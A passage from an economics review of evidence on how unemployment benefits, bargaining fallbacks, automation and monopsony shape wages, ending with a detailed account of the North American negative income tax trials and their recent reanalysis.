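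The stated wages do track behavior, since people who registered twice tended to stay on benefits longer the time they had asked for a higher wage. But 35% of people gave exactly the legal minimum wage. Someone who would have worked for less had little reason to say so, and longer benefits could have raised their true limit without changing their answer. People also answered only at registration, when the extra weeks of benefits were often a year or more away. Even among those with the shortest work histories, whose benefits would run out soonest, the elasticity was only 0.01.

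The French reform changed how long benefits last, not the weekly amount. On the weekly amount, Le Barbanchon, Schmieder and Weber describe a survey by Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller, who questioned unemployment insurance recipients in New Jersey every week for up to 12 weeks. On average, recipients' reservation wages were about equal to their previous wages. A higher weekly benefit made almost no difference to reservation wages, though the estimate varied somewhat depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. They also stayed flat when benefits ran out, and fell over time only among older people and those with savings.

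In the search model, by contrast, raising b from $8 to $10 lifts the cutoff by 4% when k is 5 and by 10% when k is 1. Only 2% to 4% of the New Jersey recipients received an offer in a given week, so k is between 2 and 4 under the assumptions above. Part of the gap may exist because b also includes savings, family help and free time, so a 25% higher benefit raises b by less than 25%. But Massenkoff also found, using more than a million audits of American benefit claims, that the weekly amount had no effect on reservation wages.

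People do not follow their stated cutoffs exactly. Many people in the New Jersey survey accepted jobs that paid less than their reservation wage, and many refused jobs that paid more, often because of the hours or the commute. The average may also hide differences between groups. In preliminary work, Arni and Zylberberg (*Unemployment Insurance and Learning*, 2018) found that inexperienced job seekers adjusted their reservation wages strongly when benefits became more generous, then lowered them as they learned what employers would pay.

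### Evidence on search effort

Le Barbanchon, Rathelot and Roulet calculate that higher reservation wages account for at most 6% of the extra time people spend unemployed when benefits last longer, and they attribute the rest to lower search effort. The worked numbers above give almost the same share. With the cutoff at $14.79, a 1% rise in it lowers the share of acceptable offers by about 2.8%. At an elasticity of 0.006, benefits that last 1% longer raise the cutoff by 0.006%, which would lengthen unemployment by less than 0.02%. The actual increase was 0.3%.

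The researchers attributed to search effort whatever reservation wages could not explain, without measuring effort itself. Le Barbanchon, Schmieder and Weber review studies that did measure it. Lichter and Schiprowski found that unemployed Germans aged 50 to 54 searched substantially less after a 2008 reform extended their benefits from 12 to 15 months. Marinescu found that ten more weeks of American benefits during the Great Recession cut applications on a large job site by about 4%. Baker and Fradkin, who used Google searches, estimated that job search fell by only 1% to 2%. Massenkoff found no effect of the weekly benefit amount on applications.

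Changes in measured search time do not fully explain why more people find jobs as their benefits run out. DellaVigna and colleagues asked unemployed Germans by text message how long they had searched the day before. Search time rose by about 8% in the two months before benefits ran out, but the rate at which people found jobs rose by about 40%. Some people may search more effectively in the same number of hours, or may delay starting a job they have already found. All of these results concern a payment that stops when a person takes a full-time job, so they cannot establish how unconditional cash affects search.

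### How much longer people stay out of work

The finding that more generous benefits lengthen unemployment is among the best supported in this field, but published studies exaggerate the effect. *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* (Cohen and Ganong, 2025) reviewed 57 studies. In the published estimates, a 10% higher weekly benefit lengthened unemployment by 4.3% on average, and a 10% longer maximum benefit period lengthened it by 4.6%. The least precise third of the estimates were more than twice as large as the most precise third, which suggests that small effects with a wide margin of error often went unpublished. Cohen and Ganong calculate that statistically significant results were 8 to 13 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

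After correcting for this, they predict that in a typical American state, a 10% higher weekly benefit lengthens the time people spend on benefits by 3.4%, and a 10% longer maximum benefit period lengthens it by 2.3%. For someone who would otherwise claim for 20 weeks, those increases are about five days and three days.

Extending the maximum duration of unemployment benefits lengthens claims more where benefits are already generous. Florida, the least generous system considered, replaces about 33% of earlier pay for at most 12 weeks. A 10% longer maximum there is predicted to lengthen claims by 1.4%. In France, which replaces 68% of pay for up to two years, the prediction is 8%. The French figure is uncertain because much of the pattern comes from studies of a single Norwegian reform. Without those studies, each additional 50 weeks of existing benefits would raise the elasticity of claim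 length with respect to maximum duration by 0.05 instead of 0.35.

Time on benefits also overstates the time people choose to stay out of work, because when benefits last longer, some people who would have been jobless anyway receive payments for more weeks. *The Causal Effect of Unemployment Duration on Wages* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2014) found that each extra month of potential benefits in Germany added about 0.3 months on benefits but 0.15 months out of work.

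### Whether waiting leads to better pay

People who can afford to wait might find better jobs, and researchers have reached opposite answers on whether they do.

Schmieder and colleagues compared Germans who claimed benefits just before and just after turning 42, when the maximum duration rose from 12 to 18 months. The older group's next jobs paid about 0.8% less. If longer benefits had led people to hold out for higher pay, the older group would have earned more than younger people who had been out of work for the same length of time, but the two groups earned about the same. Schmieder and colleagues conclude that reservation wages did not affect which jobs people took. Pay fell because people were out of work longer. The six extra months of benefits kept people out of work for about 0.9 months more, and each additional month lowered the daily wage in the next job by a little under 1%, which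 fits the 0.8% loss. Skills may fade in that time, or employers may grow wary of people who have been jobless for long.

In Austria, the maximum duration of unemployment benefits rises from 30 to 39 weeks at age 40 for people with a long work history. Nekoei and Weber (2015), in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, found that people just above that age took two days longer to find work than people just below it, and earned 0.5% more when they did. They were also less likely to take a pay cut of more than 40%, and tended to join firms that paid their other staff better.

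Nekoei and Weber attribute the conflicting results to two opposing effects. Longer benefits let people choose jobs more carefully, which raises their pay, but also keep them out of work longer, which lowers it. Where longer benefits mainly lead people to search less, pay falls overall. Consistent with this, studies that find longer delays also tend to find lower wages. At the German rate of decline, the two extra days out of work in Austria would have lowered pay by only about 0.05%, so even a small gain from choosing carefully would show up.

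The German conclusion that reservation wages don't matter does not hold everywhere. Hernandez Martinez, Liu and Grice (2023), in *Estimating Duration Dependence on Re-employment Wages When Reservation Wages Are Binding*, compared Spanish workers whose work histories fell just above or below the thresholds for longer benefits. Just after the shorter benefits ran out, workers who had lost benefits took jobs paying about 3% less than workers still receiving them. At other times the two groups' wage losses were the same. The study also found that each month out of work lowered daily wages by 0.8%, as in Germany, but hourly wages by only 0.25%, and the hourly decline could be due to chance. Most of the daily loss came from people who could not find full-time work.

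Across 12 estimates from eight studies, Le Barbanchon, Schmieder and Weber find that a 10% more generous benefit lowers the wage in a person's next job by about 0.3% on average, though most of the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) finds that pay in existing jobs rose by less than one cent per extra dollar of benefit in the Austrian reforms it studied. On this evidence, longer or higher unemployment insurance gives people income and time but does little to raise the lowest wage at which employers can hire.

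The timing of payments may matter more than the total. Lindner and Reizer studied a Hungarian reform that paid more in the early weeks and less later, without changing the total a person could claim. People found work sooner and at higher pay. Not counting these changes in behavior, the reform cost the government about $119 per unemployed worker. Shorter unemployment saved about $77, and taxes on higher wages brought in $194.

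### Downturns and the pandemic supplements

If benefits matter more when offers are rare, they should raise reservation wages more in a recession. Researchers have mostly studied whether benefits lengthen unemployment more in recessions instead, and they disagree. *UI Benefit Generosity and Labor Supply, 2002–20* cites studies that find the same or a smaller effect in downturns and one that finds a larger effect. Searching may be so unrewarding in a recession that benefits make little difference to effort, which would explain a smaller effect. A larger effect is possible because new jobs pay less, so the same benefit may replace more of the pay a person could expect. Cohen and Ganong find that the unemployment rate does little to predict the size of a study's estimate.

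The largest American test came in 2020, when Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment payment from April to July, and many people received more than their old jobs had paid. In 2021 it added $300 a week until September. Using bank records, Ganong, Noel and colleagues found that the supplements greatly increased spending and only slightly slowed the return to work.

The supplements were a poor test of a lasting benefit. Many employers had closed, some people were waiting for their old employer to call them back, and taking a job could mean catching the virus. The payments were also temporary. In the search model, a payment that will stop in a few months raises the cutoff much less than a permanent one, because a person who refuses a job to keep the payment could lose years of wages. A permanent supplement of the same size could therefore have a much larger effect on which jobs people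 accept.

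## How fallback options divide the gains from a job

Unemployment insurance seems to have little effect on the lowest wage people will accept, but public support could still affect pay. Many people earn more than this reservation wage, and how much more depends partly on the alternatives they and their employer each have.

### The bargaining formula

Suppose an employer would pay at most p dollars an hour for a job, and a worker would accept anything above b. Any wage between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal. The most common model of how they settle on one is Nash bargaining, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. It picks the wage w that makes (w − b)^φ × (p − w)^(1 − φ) as large as possible, which works out as

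w = b + φ(p − b)

where φ is the worker's bargaining share, a number between 0 and 1. In this section b is the worker's whole fallback, including benefits, free time and the chance of another job, so it equals the reservation wage. (In the search model, b was only the person's income while searching.)

If a job produces $20 (p), the worker's fallback is worth $8 (b), and the worker gets 30% of the gains (φ = 0.3), there is $12 to divide. The wage is $8 plus 30% of $12, or $11.60. If better support raises b to $10, the wage rises to $13.00. The worker gains $1.40 from a $2 improvement in their fallback because each extra dollar of b raises the wage by 1 − φ, or $0.70.

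A machine that could do the job lowers p:

| Most the employer will pay (p) | Wage if b is $8 | Wage if b is $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $11.60 | $13.00 |
| $14 | $9.80 | $11.20 |
| $11 | $8.90 | $10.30 |
| $9 | $8.30 | No deal |

As the machine gets cheaper, pay falls toward the fallback. The better fallback raises pay by $1.40 an hour until p drops below $10. Below that, no wage suits both sides, and the employer buys the machine. If p is $9, the worker is no worse off for refusing the job, since it would have paid at most $9 and they value their fallback at $10. But taxpayers then support someone who would have worked for $8.30 under the less generous system.

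### The employer's fallback

The machine's cost sets a ceiling on the wage because the employer can buy the machine instead. A machine can lower pay even if the employer is not sure of getting one. Suppose the chance to automate the job at some point is worth $4 an hour to the employer. Then p falls from $20 to $16, and with b at $8 the wage falls from $11.60 to $10.40, even though the employer has not bought a machine. Each dollar added to the value of the employer's fallback lowers the wage by φ dollars, so workers with a larger bargaining share lose more. With φ at 0.5, the same chance to automate would cut the wage by $2, from $14 to $12.

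Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Robots or Workers?*, build this threat into a model of the whole economy. A firm with an unfilled job can wait for an applicant or have a robot do the work, for a one-time cost that varies from case to case. In a boom, workers produce more and could expect higher pay, but robots also become more valuable, which strengthens the firm's position and holds wages down. The option to automate also makes an open position worth more to a firm, so firms create more of them. The model, fitted to American data from 1964 to 2018, implies that firms automate about 10% of unfilled positions each quarter. The published version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024), keeps the central argument. The estimates come from national totals for wages, vacancies and unemployment, not from observed negotiations, so they show only that the threat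 could explain why wages move so little.

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) found, in American survey data on individual workers, that wages were lower in jobs that were easier to automate, even where firms had not automated them. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. The formula predicts this pattern, because workers with more bargaining power have more to lose when the employer's fallback improves.

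### When pay cannot fall

In the formula, the employer and worker always agree on a wage if one exists that suits both. Real pay is often less flexible. Suppose a union contract sets a job's wage at $20 an hour, the worker could earn $15 elsewhere, and a machine costs $18. With φ at 0.3, the formula gives a wage of $15.90, and the worker would stay. Under the contract, the employer buys the machine and saves $2 an hour. The economy loses $3 an hour, because it spends $18 on a machine to free up a worker whose time is worth $15 elsewhere.

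Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that automation has eliminated rents on a large scale. A rent is the gap between a worker's pay and what the worker could earn elsewhere. Firms gain the most from automating jobs with large rents, so they automate those first. In American data from 1980 to 2016, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell most for workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of their group. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute a fifth of the exposed groups' relative wage decline to lost rents, and calculate that the resulting inefficiency offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation.

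The period ends before AI could do much office work, so these numbers cover industrial machines and older software. They suggest that cheap machines put a job with a high wage fixed by contract at greater risk than a job with an equally high wage that the employer can renegotiate. Public support that leaves the contract wage unchanged would not affect the employer's decision about whether to replace the worker, but it would reduce what the worker loses when the job ends.

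### When employers set the wage

Many employers, like the language school in Paris, announce a wage instead of bargaining with each applicant. If workers have few alternatives, an employer has monopsony power, meaning it can pay less than their work is worth and still fill most of its positions.

Suppose that nobody will work for an employer at $8 an hour, and that each extra dollar attracts ten more people. Each person's work is worth $20 an hour to the employer, which must pay everyone the same wage. Its profit is (20 − w) × 10 × (w − 8), which is largest at $14, halfway between $8 and $20. At that wage it hires 60 people. If better support raises everyone's reservation wage by $2, the most profitable wage becomes $15. Pay rises without any negotiation, but the employer hires only 50 people.

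Now suppose a machine can do the same work for $14 an hour. The employer does best by paying $11, hiring 30 people and using machines for the rest. Another 30 people would have worked for between $11 and $14, less than the machines cost. The employer does not hire them because it would then have to raise the wages of everyone already there. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony power encourages excessive automation for this reason.

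A legal minimum wage can correct some of this. At a minimum of $13, the employer would hire all 50 people willing to work at that wage, since each still costs $1 less than a machine. Both pay and human employment would rise. At a minimum of $14.50, it would hire no one. When employers have monopsony power, the minimum wage can therefore rise somewhat without reducing employment, but by less as machines get cheaper.

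Recent American evidence suggests that AI may be adding to this power. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations where AI could do much of the work with those where it could do little, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By 2025, the median hourly wage in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9% relative to the least exposed, with no detectable difference in employment. Starting pay for new positions had fallen by 10.8% by mid-2026. Workers in the exposed occupations also became much less likely to move straight to another job, but no more likely to drop out of work.

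Azar and colleagues also measured how much pay affected whether people left their jobs. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, a 1% higher wage reduced departures by about 5.2% before ChatGPT and by 2.9% afterwards. If people are less likely to leave over pay, an employer can pay them less. By a standard formula, a worker whose output is worth $20 an hour would have earned about $18.20 before and $17.10 after.

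The formula assumes that employers set wages only by weighing profit against losing workers, which is often untrue, so the dollar figures are illustrations. The estimated fall in wages also depends on the method, and without reweighting the data to make exposed and unexposed occupations more alike, the average effect on median wages was about a quarter as large. Employers may have gained power simply because they wanted fewer people for these tasks. Whatever the cause, workers' alternatives seem to have worsened before their jobs disappeared.

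### Four Austrian benefit reforms

If a worker's fallback affects pay, raising unemployment benefits should raise the wages of people who already have jobs. Jäger and colleagues tested this with four reforms in Austria, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised benefits for people in one part of the earnings range and left benefits for everyone else unchanged. The 1985 reform raised the maximum benefit by 29%. The researchers compared the pay growth of employees whose potential benefits had increased with that of employees just outside the affected range.

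The bargaining formula does not predict that pay will rise by 1 − φ for each extra dollar of benefits, because the benefit is only part of the fallback. Most people who leave a job soon find another. If someone would spend a share τ of the time after leaving on benefits, and the rest in a new job, then their fallback is roughly

b = τ × benefit + (1 − τ) × next wage

In Austria τ was about 10%. For φ the researchers used 0.1, because other studies find that pay rises by about 10 cents when a firm's output per worker rises by a dollar. An extra dollar of benefits then raises the fallback directly by about 10 cents, and the wage by about 9 cents. But the worker would also bargain with the next employer from a stronger position, so the next wage would rise too, which improves the fallback again. Adding up all these rounds gives

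change in wage per dollar = (1 − φ)τ ÷ [1 − (1 − φ)(1 − τ)]

or 48 cents. Allowing for time out of work without benefits brings the prediction down to 24 cents.

The actual effect was close to zero. In the researchers' preferred estimates, an extra dollar of benefits changed pay by −0.7 cents after one year and −1.4 cents after two, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 3 cents. Even the largest estimate was under 3 cents. The formula would produce numbers this small only if φ were close to 1, meaning that workers already receive nearly everything their work is worth.

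### Why pay did not respond

A worker's threat to leave is weak if people who quit get no benefits. Quitting generally disqualifies a person in the United States, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain, and people who quit in Germany have to wait 12 weeks, but in Austria they can claim after four. Pay also didn't respond to benefits among people hired out of unemployment, who had no job to quit. The rules on quitting therefore can't explain the Austrian result, but they are a reason to expect no larger effect in countries with stricter rules.

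Employers may also ignore individual fallbacks when they set pay. A firm with one wage for each position cannot pay more to the one employee whose potential benefit has gone up. The researchers therefore calculated the average increase in potential benefits across each firm's staff. Firms where the average rose more did not raise pay by nearly as much as predicted. Firms had room to respond even though collective agreements cover about 95% of Austrian workers, because the agreements set minimum rates and average pay in manufacturing was more than 20% above them.

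The study compares workers in the same labor market, so it cannot rule out that competition raised pay equally for those with and without higher benefits.

There is less support for two other explanations, that employers are slow to change wages and that workers don't know what benefits they could claim. Pay had not responded after two years, or at firms that change pay often. In surveys, Austrians knew what they could claim, and people who had often dealt with the benefit system got no larger raises than others.

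Perhaps the relevant fallback is a rival job offer rather than unemployment. An employee with an offer of $12 from another firm can bargain from $12, whether benefits would be worth $8 or $10. This would also fit the American finding that pay fell in occupations where people moved between employers less often. But it does not explain the pay of people hired out of unemployment, who usually have no rival offer. Jäger and colleagues also point to a model by Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom in which neither side seriously threatens to walk away, and each can only hold out for another round of talks. In that model, the fallback matters only if the talks might collapse.

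These results come from a labor market where most people found new work fairly quickly. If AI made jobs so scarce that people spent half their time on benefits after a job ended, the formula would predict a raise of 82 cents per dollar of benefits. The Austrian data offer little support for that, since workers with a high risk of long unemployment got no larger raises than others. But even those workers were expected to spend only about 20% of their time on benefits, so nobody has tested the prediction in a market where jobs are that scarce.

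### Unconditional cash in a bargain

In the worked example, cash that people kept when they worked did not change their reservation wage, as long as an extra dollar mattered as much to a richer person as to a poorer one. Bernhard and colleagues, who ran a basic income trial in Germany, show that under the same condition, such cash does not change the wage people bargain for either.

If people value extra dollars less as they get richer, a higher basic income can either raise or lower what an employer spends on a worker. In the model, job offers arrive at random, as in McCall's, but the employer and applicant then bargain over both pay and working conditions that cost the employer money, such as flexible hours or a safer workplace. If the employer's total spending on pay and conditions rises with the basic income, the worker has gained bargaining power on top of the cash. If it falls, the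 employer has captured part of the basic income.

In an online supplement, Bernhard and colleagues consider cases where the employer has all the bargaining power and offers the lowest wage the worker will accept. Suppose a person's satisfaction from income is its square root, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and being free from work adds 15 points. With a basic income of $100 a week, being out of work is worth 10 + 15 = 25 points. If only money matters in a job, the worker needs a total income of $625 to match that, so the lowest wage they will accept is $525. If the basic income rises to $144, being out of work is worth 27 points, the matching income is $729, and the lowest wage rises to $585. The wage rises because the extra cash adds more satisfaction out of work than in work, where the person already has more money.

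Now suppose the worker also gets satisfaction from the square root of whatever the employer spends on conditions. The cheapest offer the worker will accept then changes as follows:

| Weekly amount | Basic income of $100 | Basic income of $144 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $56.25 | $38.25 |
| Spending on conditions | $156.25 | $182.25 |
| Employer's total cost | $212.50 | $220.50 |

The worker's position improves by $8 a week, but the wage falls by $18, because a person with more cash prefers better conditions to more pay. Anyone who looked only at wages would wrongly conclude that the basic income had weakened the worker.

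A basic income can also weaken the worker's position in the model. If being free from work adds only 5 points, raising the basic income from $100 to $144 cuts the employer's total cost from $12.50 to 50 cents. But the wage in this case is negative. At a basic income of $100, the worker would pay the employer about $44 a week for a job with conditions worth $56. In all the supplement's examples, the employer gains from the basic income only where people would pay to work, which a legal minimum wage would rule out. The result could differ under other assumptions about what people value, and Bernhard and colleagues treat whether a basic income strengthens or weakens workers as a question for evidence. In the German trial, recipients and non-recipients named about the same lowest wage they would accept for a new job.

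When working conditions are fixed and workers cannot bargain over them, the model predicts that a basic income makes some pleasant jobs with low output worth taking and some unpleasant jobs worth refusing.

Kasy, who also worked on the German study, and Lehner make a firmer claim in a brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity. They argue that unconditional support strengthens workers because they keep it if they leave a bad job, while support that depends on having a job weakens them because a worker who leaves loses both the wage and the benefit. It follows directly from the formula that unconditional support strengthens workers more than work-based support does. But cash strengthens workers compared with no support only if extra money matters more to people without a wage, as in the square-root example, so the gain should be largest for people with few savings and little other income.

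Kasy and Lehner accept that a basic income could help employers in one way. If people with more cash care less about small differences in pay, fewer of them will leave over a low wage. In the formula that Azar and colleagues use, an employer pays $15 for work worth $20 if a 1% higher wage attracts 3% more workers, but $13.33 if it attracts only 2% more. Kasy and Lehner report no sign of this effect in the evidence so far, but the German trial had only 107 recipients, too few for employers to change what they offered everyone.

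Cheap machines limit how much workers can gain from a stronger bargaining position. In the example where only money matters, if a machine could do the week's work for $550, the employer would hire the worker at $525 but not at $585, so the higher basic income would end the job. Where workers also value good conditions, the employer's total cost rises only from $212.50 to $220.50, so the job would survive unless the machine cost less than $220.50.

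## What the negative income tax trials found

Between 1968 and 1982, governments in the United States and Canada paid a negative income tax to thousands of families and compared how much they worked with how much families who did not receive it worked. Bargaining models depend on assumptions about what people value, but these trials recorded what people did when they could afford to work less. They are still the main evidence on the negative income tax, although recent reanalysis has overturned some of their best-known results.

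### Guarantee, withdrawal rate and cost

Support under a negative income tax ends at the break-even point, which is the guarantee divided by the withdrawal rate. No government can combine a high guarantee and a low withdrawal rate with a low cost, because both raise the break-even point and so make more families eligible.

Burtless (1986), in *The Work Response to a Guaranteed Income*, reports simulations of four national plans that would have replaced American cash welfare and food stamps. The costs are in 1985 dollars, and the poverty line for a family of four that year was about $11,000.

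| Guarantee | Withdrawal rate | Break-even point | Families receiving support | Extra yearly cost | Hours worked by couples on support | Hours worked by all couples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,250 | 50% | $16,500 | 24% | $16.3 billion | −9.5% | −1.4% |
| $8,250 | 70% | $11,800 | 12% | $4.5 billion | −15.8% | −0.5% |
| $11,000 | 50% | $22,000 | 43% | $61.1 billion | −10.0% | −3.5% |
| $11,000 | 70% | $15,700 | 20% | $25.7 billion | −20.6% | −1.5% |

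With the higher guarantee, raising the withdrawal rate from 50% to 70% saves more than half the cost. The couples who still qualify work much less, since they keep only 30 cents of each dollar they earn. But so many couples no longer qualify that total hours fall by less than at the 50% rate. A second simulation, with a different base year and different estimates of how people respond, put the cost of the two poverty-line plans at $55.5 billion and $15.4 billion.

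Under the plan with an $11,000 guarantee and a 50% rate, a couple who earn $10,000 and had no support before would receive $6,000, and the income and substitution effects would both lead them to work less. A single mother whose welfare now falls by a dollar for each dollar she earns would keep half her pay under the plan, so the substitution effect would lead her to work more, while a higher guarantee would lead her to work less.

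### The five trials

The first trial began in New Jersey under the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the federal antipoverty program. In Levine, Watts and colleagues' *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2005), Harold Watts, one of the original researchers, recalls that the team wanted to know whether an income guarantee would produce "a generation of layabouts". They therefore started with families who already worked. Later trials added single mothers.

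| Trial | Families | Guarantee | Withdrawal rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 urban couples | 50% to 125% of the poverty line | 30% to 70% | 3 years |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809, mostly couples | 50% to 100% | 30% to 70% | 3 years |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 Black families, 59% headed by single mothers | 77% or 101% | 40% or 60% | 3 years |
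| Seattle and Denver, 1970–82 | 4,800, 39% headed by single mothers | 92% to 135% | 50% or 70%, or a rate that fell as income rose | Mostly 3 or 5 years |
| Manitoba, 1975–78 | About 1,300, including some single adults | C$3,800 to C$5,800 a year | 35%, 50% or 75% | 3 years |

In most places a lottery assigned each family to one of the plans or to a control group. High guarantees for the poorest families would have used up the budget, so the organizers gave those families a smaller chance of getting the generous plans. As a result, only families with similar incomes had the same odds.

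Control families could still claim ordinary welfare, so the trials compared a negative income tax with existing support, which was limited for couples and more substantial for single mothers.

### How much less people worked

*A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings* (Robins, 1985) concluded that husbands in the four American trials cut their work by about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. Karl Widerquist, who has reviewed the trials several times, gives Robins's average reductions as 89 hours a year for husbands (5%), 117 for wives (21%) and 123 for single mothers (13%). Burtless's average reductions are 119 hours for husbands (7%), 93 for wives (17%) and 133 for single mothers (17%).

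Robins's figures apply to a guarantee at the poverty line and a 50% withdrawal rate. Burtless averaged the differences between treatment and control groups under whatever plans the trials used, and gave larger trials more weight. Seattle and Denver count for 56% of his average for couples and 66% for single mothers, and the typical guarantee there was about 115% of the poverty line. More generous plans would explain why he finds larger reductions for husbands and single mothers, but not why he finds a smaller one for wives. The figures for wives were less reliable because few of them had jobs, and in New Jersey and the rural trial the results depended on a handful of women.

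Few men responded by working a shorter week. Moffitt found that most did not respond at all, and that total hours worked fell because a small number spent longer between jobs. In Gary, steel layoffs put many people out of work early in the trial, and the control group returned to work faster than the families receiving payments. Moffitt thinks those families were probably using the negative income tax as unemployment insurance. The longer job searches brought no visible gain in earnings while the trials lasted.

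The guarantee affected how much people worked more than the withdrawal rate did. An extra $20 a week, in 1977 dollars, cut weekly work by 0.4 hours for husbands, 0.8 for wives and 1.8 for single mothers. Moffitt calculated that lowering the guarantee from the poverty line to 65% of it would have made the reductions in work smaller by about 2 percentage points for husbands, 6 for wives and 11 for single mothers.

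These responses were smaller than most economists had estimated, but they still offset much of the extra support. In Seattle and Denver, couples received $2,700 a year more in support than the control group and earned almost $1,800 less. As Burtless points out, taxpayers spent about $3 to raise these families' incomes by $1.

### Unreported earnings and missing families

Families on a negative income tax had a reason to underreport their earnings that control families lacked, because lower reported earnings brought larger payments. Researchers in Gary, Seattle and Denver checked the families' answers against employers' reports to the unemployment insurance system. For single mothers in Gary, the estimated fall in hours shrank from 28% to about 9%. In Seattle and Denver, the estimated fall in wives' earnings almost disappeared, while the results for husbands and single mothers changed little.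 Hidden earnings cost taxpayers as much as lost earnings, but people who hid earnings were working more than the surveys suggested.

Missing families caused the opposite error. The original New Jersey analysis covered only 693 of the 1,357 families because it dropped couples who separated or missed too many interviews. It also left out the first and last six months. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, restored the missing families and months. They also went through the paper files of the Manitoba trial, which had closed without money for analysis. The only published study of how much participants worked in that trial reported 612 control families in Winnipeg, but official documents list 370. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce the study's results. Their sample has 821 couples, 65% more than were previously available.

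The table compares their estimates for couples with the earlier ones, which come from Burtless for the American trials and Widerquist's review for Manitoba.

| Trial | Husbands' hours, earlier | Husbands' hours, reanalysis | Wives' hours, earlier | Wives' hours, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −1% | No clear change | −25% | −36% |
| Manitoba (Winnipeg) | −1% | −8% | −3% | −26% |
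| Seattle and Denver | −9% | −10% (Denver only) | −18% | −21% (Denver only) |

The 36% figure for New Jersey wives looks large because they worked so few hours to begin with. It amounts to 86 hours a year, fewer than in Denver or Manitoba. Riddell and Riddell found some sign that dropout distorted the results for New Jersey husbands' hours, but no sign of this in Denver or Manitoba.

### Groups that differed from the start

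Riddell and Riddell left Seattle and Gary out of these estimates because the families on support differed from the control group before payments began. They cite an early sign of the problem in Price and Song's *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2018), which found a gap in hours worked before the trial among Seattle families with two or more children.

The likely cause is the timing of enrollment. Seattle's aerospace industry was collapsing, and unemployment in the city reached 14% in 1971. The whole control group joined in December 1970, but half the families on support joined between August and October 1971, after many more people had lost their jobs. Any later difference in work between the groups could reflect the recession as well as the payments. Enrollment in Gary was similarly uneven as its steel industry cut jobs.

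This matters most for single mothers, because the standard estimate for them comes entirely from Gary, Seattle and Denver. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2021) adjusted for the earlier differences and found no effect on single mothers' work in either Gary or Seattle. In Denver, those who had jobs before the trial worked about 10% less, while those who had been on welfare worked about 35% more. In Manitoba, single mothers on the negative income tax worked 210 more hours a year than the control group, or about a third more.

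The pattern fits the worked example, where cutting the withdrawal rate from 100% to 50% lowered the lowest acceptable wage from $12.50 to $10. Manitoba's welfare system took back nearly every dollar earned, while the American federal withdrawal rate was then 67%, so single mothers in Manitoba had more to gain from the change. But the Manitoba result comes from only 136 women.

### Short trials and long-run effects

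People may react differently to a payment that will end in three years than to a permanent one. Watts compares the trials to a sale on laundry soap, because time off cost less in lost pay for three years and people had a reason to take more of it during that time. But a permanent payment makes a family much richer over a lifetime, which should reduce work more.

In Seattle and Denver, husbands in families with five years of support eventually cut their hours by 13%, about twice as much as those with three years. Wives in the five-year group cut theirs by 27% and single mothers by 32%. Burtless nevertheless judged that the trials understated the lasting effect of a modest plan by no more than a third, partly because women on three-year plans seem to have overreacted to the withdrawal rate. The hours figures and Burtless's estimate both include the Seattle families.

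The organizers promised about 150 Denver families 20 years of support but canceled it in 1980, so no trial has shown how people behave over decades of guaranteed support.

Price and Song followed the Seattle and Denver participants through Social Security records up to 2013. They could identify about half of the participants from families with several children. In their 2017 draft, adults who had received support earned about $1,800 (7.4%) a year less than the control group after the trial. They were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not clearly more likely to receive them. Their children's earnings and use of disability benefits did not differ from those of the control group's children.

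Most of the earnings gap appeared between the ages of 50 and 60, even though the two groups had worked and earned about the same in the two years after the payments stopped. Perhaps people saved some of the money and retired earlier. They may also have moved into different kinds of work, since people from the three-year plans later held jobs that required slightly less reasoning, mathematics and language (Price and Song, *Online Appendix*, 2025). Price and Song adjust for earnings before the trial, but that may not fully remove the imbalance in Seattle, so the size of the long-run loss is less certain than the short-run fall in hours.

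### How politicians read the results

The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978) contrasts two readings of the same data from the New Jersey trial. The federal welfare department called the changes in work "generally quite small", while John Cogan of the Rand Corporation found a large drop in work among white husbands.

In 1970, the Nixon administration pressed the researchers for early results to support its Family Assistance Plan, a proposed income guarantee for families. Preliminary findings showed only a moderate loss of work, and opponents in Congress dismissed them as premature. When President Carter proposed his own reform in the late 1970s, many newspapers treated any loss of work as a failure. The researchers had expected some loss and were pleased that it was not larger.

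A finding about marriage did more political damage. An early analysis of the Seattle and Denver trials reported that marriages broke up over 50% more often among families receiving payments. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had backed Nixon's plan, withdrew his support for a guaranteed income. By 1986, the papers in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* had found no reliable evidence of a large effect. Riddell and Riddell found more separations among families receiving payments only in Seattle, where the groups were not comparable. They found no clear difference in Denver or Manitoba.

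The benefits received less attention. In North Carolina, children in families on support had better school attendance and test scores, and in Gary the mothers most at risk had fewer underweight babies. In Manitoba, about 73% of wives on the negative income tax were satisfied with their husbands' help at home, compared with 57% in the control group.

### Why the trials could not test wages

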